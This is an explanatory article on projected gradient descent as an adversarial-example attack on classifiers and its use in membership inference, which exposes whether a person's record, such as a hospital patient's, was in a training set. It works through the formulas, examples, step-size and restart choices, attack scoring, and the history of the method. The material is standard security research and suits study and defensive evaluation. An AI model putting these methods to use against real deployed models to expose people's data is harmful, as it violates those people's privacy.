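# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack and its use in attacks on model privacy

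## Background: adversarial examples and membership inference

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the input to a machine-learning model in small steps, using the model's gradients to choose the direction of each step. After each step, it moves the result back inside a fixed distance of the original input. Computer security researchers use PGD mainly to make adversarial examples, such as photographs that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network misclassifies. Attackers also use it to learn about a model's training data, most often through membership inference, which is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

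Researchers initially studied adversarial examples and membership inference separately. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) described this separation as a big limitation of earlier research. Each subject has its own vocabulary, and work on privacy attacks that use PGD uses terms from both.

### Classifiers, loss and two gradients

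Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ (an image, a row of medical measurements) and outputs one probability for each possible class. A network for three kinds of animal might output 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and researchers call the probabilities confidence values. Inside the network, the last layer produces unbounded scores $z_i$ named logits, and a function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

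$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a number for how wrong an output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. If $p_y$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ puts on the true label $y$, the loss is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = -\log p_y$$

The loss depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. If the animal in the picture is a cat, the loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. If it is a fox, the loss is −log 0.03, or about 3.5.

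The loss depends on two sets of numbers, the weights and the input, and one can ask of either how the loss would respond to a tiny change. The answer is a gradient, a list with one slope for each number. Training holds the data fixed and moves the weights downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $B$ is a small batch of training records and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, using the gradient $\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$. This gradient has one slope per pixel, which shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients. PGD repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and corrects it whenever it strays too far from the original.

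### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The change has to point in the right direction, so random noise of the same size usually doesn't have this effect. The paper also reported that other networks misclassified many of the same images, including networks with a different number of layers or a different training set.

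An untargeted adversarial example is meant to make the model predict any wrong label, while a targeted one is meant to make it predict a wrong label chosen by the attacker. An untargeted attacker increases the loss on the true label, and a targeted attacker decreases the loss on the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, since any successful targeted attack also produces a wrong label.

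A change counts as small if the altered input lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, where $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring this distance are most common. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with brightness values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes them to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76).

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel. The changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04, so the distance is 0.04.
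- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.

Suppose the attacker instead brightens all three pixels by 0.04. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is still 0.04, but the $\ell_2$ distance rises to about 0.07. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 therefore allows both pictures, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 allows only the first. The gap between the two distances grows with the size of the image. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.04 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.2. Interpreting a value of $\epsilon$ therefore requires knowing both the norm and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner add that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

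The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. An adversarial example lies across this boundary from the original record, so the record's distance to the boundary equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attack may not find the smallest one, so the size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the distance.

What an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, typically confidence values. Label-only access is the most restricted kind of black-box access, because the attacker sees only the predicted label. An attacker without the weights can still craft adversarial examples on a different model, which may also fool the target, or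 search for them by querying the target many times.

Privacy researchers usually use "white-box" for an attacker who has a model's weights and gradients but not its training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this attacker "gray-box" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, who would therefore have no need to infer membership.

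### Membership inference as a game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom et al., 2017) defines membership inference as a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population (a non-member).
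3. The attacker receives the record with its true label, and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

Without the model, the attacker can do no better than 50%, because members and non-members come from the same population. The test is designed this way so that any success above 50% must come from information the model reveals.

The attacker in this game already holds the record and wants to learn whether it was in the training set. The harm depends on what the training set was. Song and colleagues observe that if a hospital trained a model on its own records, membership means that the person was once a patient there. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. The model can't be used to diagnose cancer, but everyone in its training set has cancer,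 so an attacker who establishes that a neighbour's data was in the set learns that the neighbour has cancer. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, in an article by Ruth Ntumba, grants that membership may reveal little when the training data covers a broad population.

Membership inference is also narrower than the ordinary idea of a privacy breach. It measures the extra risk that a person takes on by being in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that has learned a real correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease. That correlation exposes everyone with the trait, whether or not they contributed data, and no useful model can avoid this.

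### Why a model gives membership away

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training records. The loss on fresh records from the same population falls as well, or the model would be useless, but it tends not to fall as far. When the difference is large, the model overfits. One crude attack follows from accuracy alone: guess "member" if the model classifies the record correctly, and "non-member" if not. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call it the gap attack. Half the time the record is a member, and the guess is right with probability $\text{acc}_\text{train}$. The other half of the time it is a non-member, and the guess is right only when the model errs, with probability $1 - \text{acc}_\text{test}$. Averaging the two gives

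$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_\text{train} - \text{acc}_\text{test}}{2}$$

If a neural network has 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, which is not unusual, the attacker is right 55% of the time. The attack is the natural baseline because it needs only one query and the predicted label. To beat it, an attacker who sees only labels must send more queries, for example on altered copies of the record.

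An attacker who sees the model's probabilities can improve on the gap attack. Suppose the model classifies a member and a non-member correctly, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.80 on the true class. The gap attack cannot tell them apart, but their losses are 0.001 and 0.22. Yeom and colleagues' loss attack uses this difference by guessing "member" when the loss falls below a threshold $\tau$. Confidence thresholding is similar, but it guesses "member" when the highest probability in the output is above a threshold, whichever class it belongs to. It does not require the true label, but it treats a confidently wrong answer as a sign of membership, which the loss attack would not.

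Loss is far from a perfect signal of membership. Song and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small images in ten classes) that had 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy. About 23% of both the training images and the test images had zero loss, so no loss threshold can distinguish members from non-members among them.

Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. If the attacker guesses "non-member" with probability proportional to the loss, and the loss counts errors, the attacker's advantage exactly equals the gap between training and test error. Their proof that overfitting is not necessary uses a contrived example, in which a malicious training procedure adds, for every record, some scrambled inputs whose labels depend on a secret key. Anyone with the key can later query the scrambled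 version of a record and check for the planted label. When convolutional networks were trained this way, the attacker could identify their training records, and the networks lost very little accuracy. An honest developer would not train a model this way, but the result shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not prove privacy.

The attacker must choose a threshold, or some better rule, without knowing which records are members. Shokri and colleagues solved this problem with shadow models. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data, splits it, and trains several models in the same way as the target. Because the attacker chose the training sets, they know which records are members of each shadow model and can label the models' outputs "in" or "out". They then train a second classifier to distinguish the two and apply it to the target. Against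 models trained on 10,000 retail records by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, this attack reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively; on a Texas hospital discharge dataset it exceeded 70%. Later attacks make finer use of shadow models. The most notable is the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares how probable a record's loss is with and without that record in training.

### How to score an attack

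Four measures are common in the literature, and they are based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members.

*Inference accuracy* is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so random guessing scores 50%. *Membership advantage* is twice the accuracy minus 1, which equals the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The *AUROC* is the probability that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member. It requires no threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. The *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* is the share of members the attacker catches when only a small share of non-members, say 1 in 1,000, may be wrongly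 flagged.

The choice among them can change which attack looks better. The table compares the gap attack described above with a hypothetical, more cautious attack, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| | Gap attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 1,000 | 101 |
| Non-members flagged | 900 | 1 |
| Inference accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Membership advantage | 0.10 | 0.10 |
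| Share of flags that are correct | 53% | 99% |

The gap attack and the cautious attack have the same accuracy and advantage, but they differ in how reliable their flags are. An example flagged by the cautious attack is almost certainly a training member, whereas one flagged by the gap attack is only slightly more likely than not to be one.

In practice, a membership inference attack can have above-chance accuracy overall and still fail to identify members reliably. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network to 92% test accuracy and ran the loss attack on it, with an inference accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack should most confidently label as members, only 48% were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no members. Its success came from recognizing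 non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

The AUROC has the same problem, because it averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attacker flags most of the population. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same AUROC of about 0.81, but one identifies far more members at very low false positive rates. To avoid this problem, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Many later papers do this, though the cut-off varies. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses 1%. The strictest cut-offs need a lot of data, since a false positive rate of 0.001% is one wrong flag in 100,000 non-members.

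*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that even this measure makes attacks look too effective, because it ignores how rare members usually are. Suppose a hospital trained its model on 1,000 people from a city of 100,000, and the attacker tests everyone. The cautious attack from the table still flags 101 members, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other 99,000 residents, or 99 people, so about half the people it flags are not members. The gap attack flags 90,100 people, of whom 1.1% are members. The objection is sound for an attacker who tests a whole population, but weaker for one who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person is a member.

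A low false positive rate is the wrong goal for some uses of membership inference. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of copyright enforcement, where missing a member may be worse than a false alarm, and reserves balanced accuracy for cases where the two errors are about equally serious.

All four measures average over records, so they also hide differences in risk between individuals. Ntumba reports on a 2026 study in *Nature* that audited medical models patient by patient. Membership inference succeeded almost every time for some patients, even where the overall results suggested that the models were broadly safe. Patients from underrepresented groups were significantly more likely to be this vulnerable.

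## How the PGD attack works, step by step

PGD searches the neighbourhood of a record for the input on which the model does worst. The attacker has a record $x$ with true label $y$, a model with fixed weights $\theta$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Writing $\delta$ for the perturbation, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

No formula gives the answer for a neural network, so PGD approaches it by repeating one small update. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update is

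$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest allowed point.

1. Start at the record, or at a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
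2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any coordinate that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or outside the valid range for a pixel.
5. Repeat from item 2 for a set number of steps.
6. If time allows, restart from other random points and keep the best result.

The name is confusing because the attack's steps increase the loss, while projected gradient descent is a standard optimization method for minimizing a function over a restricted set. Maximizing the loss is the same as minimizing its negative, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack as PGD on the negative loss. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture at the Swiss university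 EPFL, fairly objects that the ascent method is "incorrectly referred to as projected gradient descent", but the name has remained in use.

### A worked example

The attack on a small logistic model can be worked out by hand. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a logit $z$, and assigns the positive label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) with no bias, so $z = 2x_1 - x_2$. The attack starts at the record (0.6, 0.4), whose true label is positive, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

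The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the weights. At the record, $p$ is 0.69, so the gradient is about (−0.62, 0.31). Its signs are (−1, +1), so lowering the first coordinate and raising the second will increase the loss.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Logit | Probability of positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |
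| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.744 |

The second step puts both coordinates 0.4 from their original values, and the projection pulls them back to the limit of 0.3. The logit is now negative, so the predicted label has flipped. Further steps change nothing, since each one moves the input to (0.1, 0.9) and the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.7).

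A single step of 0.3 would have reached the same point. The model is linear, so the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere and the attacker doesn't need to recompute them. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the general result that the best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of a linear model moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ and shifts the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the shift is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which takes the logit from 0.8 to −0.1. An image has thousands of coordinates, so the shift can be large even when the perturbation is too small to see.

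### Why one step is often not enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$ from the record. It works well if the gradient at the record is close to the gradient across the whole neighbourhood. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a long step can go past the best point.

Suppose moving a distance $d$ in some direction raises the loss by $g(d) = d - 2.5d^2$, for $d$ up to 0.3. The slope, $1 - 5d$, is positive until $d = 0.2$ and negative after that. A single step of 0.3 raises the loss by 0.3 − 0.225 = 0.075. Four steps of 0.05 raise it by 0.1 and reach $d = 0.2$, where the attack stops because the slope is zero.

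With steps of 0.08, the attack does slightly worse. It moves to 0.08, 0.16 and then 0.24, where the slope is negative, so it steps back to 0.16. From then on it alternates between 0.16 and 0.24, and the gain is 0.096 at both points. A fixed step size can therefore keep the attack moving back and forth across a maximum without reaching it, however many steps it takes.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, then tested it with attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

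### The starting point

Some versions start at the record, as in Song and colleagues' formula. Others first add uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each coordinate, because the gradient at the record can be misleading. According to the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained on PGD examples that always start at the data point can learn a loss surface that is shallow at that point and steep very close by. An attacker who starts at the data point would then get a poor direction for the first step.

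*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that random starts can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%. Random starts also make the result vary between runs, which adds noise to any measurement an attacker takes from it.

### The gradient

PGD computes a new gradient at every step and relies entirely on it to move the input. If the gradient is zero, the input doesn't move, and the model looks robust only because the attack failed.

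Very confident predictions can cause this. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, every term is also almost 0, and a computer may round the result to exactly zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence where this happened in nearly every coordinate. They divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, and PGD became much more effective.

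This matters for privacy because training tends to make a model very confident on its training records. Rounding is most likely to leave PGD without a direction on images like those for which Song and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had zero loss.

Some models have no useful gradient. If a defence rounds the pixel values before the model classifies the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. For a preprocessing step whose output is close to its input, such as noise removal, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests running the step as normal but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.

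### The direction and size of a step

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the sizes of the slopes. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this is the right choice. If no coordinate may move by more than $\alpha$, the loss rises fastest (to a first approximation) when every coordinate moves by the full $\alpha$ in its own best direction. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the corresponding step divides the gradient by its length:

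$$x^t + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

This keeps the relative sizes of the slopes, so the pixels with the most influence move furthest.

Both rules fix how far each step goes, whatever the size of the gradient. A step along the raw gradient may barely change the input. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks* measured input gradients on images with 3,072 numbers each and found $\ell_2$ lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

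If the step size is too small, PGD runs out of steps before it reaches the edge of the budget. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, had this problem when they attacked a small neural network that detects phishing web addresses. They ran ten steps of 0.01 with budgets up to 0.3, so PGD could never move a feature by more than 0.1, while FGSM moved it by the full budget. Averaged over the budgets, the network's accuracy was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM, which made PGD look weaker even though it is the stronger method. A test with other step sizes confirmed that the step size was the cause.

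If the step is too large, the attack jumps over good points, as in the example with $g(d)$. Croce and Hein tried fixed steps from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$, using a version of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the best value they reached by other means. Their variant, Auto-PGD, halves the step when progress stalls. Ordinary PGD often uses a step of a quarter of the budget, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does.

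### Projection and valid inputs

The projection enforces the budget. For $\ell_\infty$ it works on each coordinate separately, replacing anything below $x_i - \epsilon$ or above $x_i + \epsilon$ with that limit. For $\ell_2$ it shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

In the worked example, the perturbation before the second projection was (−0.4, 0.4), with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.57. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.3, the projection would shrink it to about (−0.21, 0.21), and the logit would still be positive at 0.16.

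The projection must measure distance from the original record. If the code mistakenly measures it from the previous step, each step stays within the stated budget but the total change can exceed it, so a successful attack doesn't show that the attack works within that budget.

A pixel also has to stay between 0 and 1. Anish Athalye's tutorial on adversarial examples clips to the $\epsilon$ range first and to the pixel range second. The second clip can't move a pixel outside the $\epsilon$ range, because the original pixel was valid and clipping can only move the new value closer to it. Without the second clip, some reported successes may be inputs that an image file can't store.

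Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round the perturbed values, which can undo a perturbation that only just worked. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, report that the rounding method affected their success rate in an attack competition. They did best by rounding each pixel towards its original value, although the competition also rewarded small perturbations.

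Rows in a table are harder to keep valid. In the phishing data used by Rajhans and Khawarev, features have only two or three possible values, so shifting one by 0.3 standard deviations generally gives a row that doesn't describe any real web address.

### How many steps and restarts

The steps have to be numerous enough to cross the allowed region. From the record, that means a total distance of $\epsilon$. From a random start it can mean almost $2\epsilon$, if a coordinate starts near one end of its range and its best value is at the other. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. Those steps cover 0.4, which is enough from the record but not from every random start. This may be one reason why longer runs did better in their tests on a network trained to resist PGD:

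| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% correct | 90.4% correct |
| 100 steps | 91.8% correct | 89.3% correct |

Once the attack can cross the allowed region, extra steps often add little. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports an error rate of about 2.8% for a robust MNIST network under 20 steps. Doubling the steps hardly changed that rate, because most of the examples had already reached the edge of the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this doubling as a routine check. It reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but mentions cases that needed a million.

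The last point is not always the best one. In the $g(d)$ example, an attack with steps of 0.3 would move to 0.3, where the slope is negative, and then return to 0, so an attacker who stopped after two steps would have gained nothing. The attacker can avoid this by recording the best point so far. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) tracks the best loss at each step and uses the curve to detect attacks that stopped too early. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) checks for a misclassification at every step of every restart.

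Restarts help because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, and each run climbs only one of them. The evidence on how much they help appears mixed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that one run is nearly as good as many. However, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported that 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, and an outside tester who added 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%.

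The two findings are compatible. An attack with restarts succeeds if any one of its runs succeeds, so a small difference in loss can change the result for an image near the decision boundary. The tester also used a subset of 1,000 images, which may account for part of the drop.

Restarts may matter less when the aim is to compare models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts raised the attack's success rate but did not change the differences between the models. The computation grows in proportion to the number of starts, since every step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Twenty starts of 100 steps take 2,000 passes in each direction for one image.

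### Targeted, reversed and other versions

A targeted attack lowers the loss on its chosen label $t$, so the gradient has a minus sign:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), t)\right)\right)$$

The $t$ in the loss is the chosen label, while the superscript $t$ still counts steps. This version is literally gradient descent. Athalye's tutorial uses a targeted attack to make an image classifier output "guacamole", with 100 steps and a budget of 2/255. Some membership inference attacks use the targeted rule to see how easily a model can be pushed towards each wrong label.

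With only two labels, moving towards the wrong one is the same as moving away from the right one, so the targeted and untargeted rules take identical steps. With more labels, the steps can differ, because the untargeted gradient gives most weight to the wrong labels that already have the highest probability, and these may not be the easiest to reach. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore advises trying both. On the MNIST network in the table above, a targeted attack with 40 steps left 92.7% of images correctly classified, compared with 93.2% for the untargeted one.

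The reversed rule lowers the loss on the *true* label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

In the logistic example, the reversed rule moves the record from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2) and then to (0.9, 0.1). The logit rises to 1.7 and the loss falls from 0.371 to 0.168. The model already classified the record correctly and is now more confident, so the result isn't an adversarial example. But many membership tests use low loss as evidence that a record was in the training data, so the reversed rule can make a record look as if the model had trained on it.

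These versions change only the objective and the direction of the step. An attacker also has good reason to replace the loss entirely, because cross-entropy is not an exact measure of misclassification. In a four-class example from Cevher, if the true class gets a probability of 0.49 and another class gets 0.51, the model is wrong and the loss is 0.71. If the true class gets 0.26 and the others get 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, the model is right, but the loss is higher, at 1.35. Maximizing cross-entropy would therefore lead an attack to choose the correctly classified output over the misclassified one.

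One alternative to cross-entropy is the margin between logits, $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$. Average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. Song and colleagues describe another option, maximizing the difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered records, which doesn't need the true label.

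The constraint can change too. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues list small rotations and shifts as alternatives to a norm, along with images that produce similar activity inside another network. Song and colleagues describe a version with no projection, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from the record, so a larger perturbation is favored only if it raises the loss enough to offset the larger penalty.

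The stopping rule also affects the resulting example. Wu and colleagues stop as soon as the input fools every model they are attacking, so the perturbation is small and the example lies just across the decision boundary. An attack that always runs for the full number of steps usually moves the input further past the boundary, and the model may assign the wrong label with very high confidence.

### A fixed budget or the smallest perturbation

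A PGD attack either finds an adversarial example within the budget $\epsilon$ or fails to find one. It doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works. In the logistic example, it returned a perturbation of 0.3, although anything over 0.8/3, or about 0.267, would have flipped the label. PGD tends to move every coordinate towards the edge of its allowed range, so the size of the perturbation often reflects the attacker's choice of $\epsilon$ more than any property of the record.

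Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation directly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define their problem as

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\delta)_i \ne y$$

with $x+\delta$ still a valid input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, draw the same line between attacks that seek the minimal perturbation and attacks that accept any perturbation below a threshold.

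Carlini and Wagner's attack is a well-known minimum-norm method. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its $\ell_2$ objective as $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathcal{L}(x+\delta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is wrong and the constant $c$ weights misclassification against perturbation size. The right $c$ differs between inputs, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that the attack finds it by binary search, running again for each value. This makes the attack slow. Wu and colleagues say that PGD is generally faster but produces larger perturbations, and that the two attacks become similar if the attacker tunes the settings for each input.

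An attacker can also use PGD to estimate the smallest successful perturbation by running it with several budgets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a binary search on $\epsilon$ for each record. In the logistic example, PGD succeeds at 0.3 and fails at 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, so the smallest successful budget lies between 0.2625 and 0.3. A few more runs would narrow the range around 0.267.

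The choice between the two kinds of attack depends on what the attacker or tester wants to measure. A fixed budget is enough to measure a model's accuracy under attack, but the result may not hold at another budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ in an $\ell_2$ test on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A privacy attacker comparing how far individual records are from the decision boundary needs a distance for each record, which a single PGD run at one budget does not provide.

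Even a minimum-norm attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Likewise, if PGD finds no adversarial example within a given perturbation budget, one may still exist.

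## Where the attack came from and how it became the standard test

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard test of robustness in 2017, but its update rule and name already existed. The rule combines a minimization method from the 1960s with an attack that security researchers built against malware detectors in 2013. Mądry and colleagues added the argument that PGD is strong enough to train and test against, and later work has supported only some of that argument.

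### Gradient projection in the 1960s

The minimization method is gradient projection, which Goldstein (1964), in *Convex programming in Hilbert space*, set out in a two-page note. Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, says that Levitin and Polyak proposed it independently a year later. The method minimizes a smooth function $f$ over a set $Q$ that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points:

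$$x_{k+1} = P_Q\left(x_k - \alpha_k \nabla f(x_k)\right)$$

Here $P_Q$ returns the nearest point of $Q$ and $\alpha_k$ sets the step size.

Bertsekas explains that this is practical only when the projection is easy to compute, such as when each variable has its own upper and lower limit or when $Q$ is a sphere. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets are these two cases, respectively. For a region bounded by arbitrary flat faces, each projection requires solving a separate optimization problem.

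The method also handles many limits at once well. When another variable reaches its limit, gradient projection continues along the boundary. Rival methods of the time stopped whenever this happened, which made them slow on control problems with a thousand variables. An attack on an image also has to handle many limits, because thousands of pixels may end up at the edge of the budget.

The step size was hard to choose because the original convergence proofs require steps below $2/L$, where $L$ is a constant that limits how fast the gradient can change, and $L is usually unknown in practice. Bertsekas proposed starting with a large step and shrinking it by a constant factor until the improvement is large enough for the distance moved. If the method accepts any improvement, however small, it can settle at a point that isn't even a local minimum.

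The usual $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD has no such safeguard, and its steps don't shrink near a maximum. In the earlier example, moving a distance $d$ raises the loss by $d - 2.5d^2$. The slope is $1 - 5d$, so $L$ is 5, and gradient projection converges with any fixed $\alpha$ below 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it moves to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on towards the peak at 0.2. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so every step has the same length, and it went back and forth across the peak.

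### Evading spam and malware filters

Researchers have questioned the security of machine learning since 2004, according to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). The first targets were linear spam filters, which an attacker could fool with a few well-chosen changes to an email. The same paper credits Biggio and his co-authors with the first gradient-based evasion attack, in 2013.

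That attack appears in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013). The detector gives each file a score $g(x)$, which is positive if the file looks malicious. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_x g(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The algorithm takes a step of fixed length down the gradient. If the result is further than $d_{\max}$ from the original, the algorithm projects it back onto the boundary of the allowed region. This is PGD, although it was not originally called that, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes it as projected gradient descent. The attack keeps lowering the score after the file has crossed the decision boundary, because a slight change to the threshold would let a defender catch files that only just cross it.

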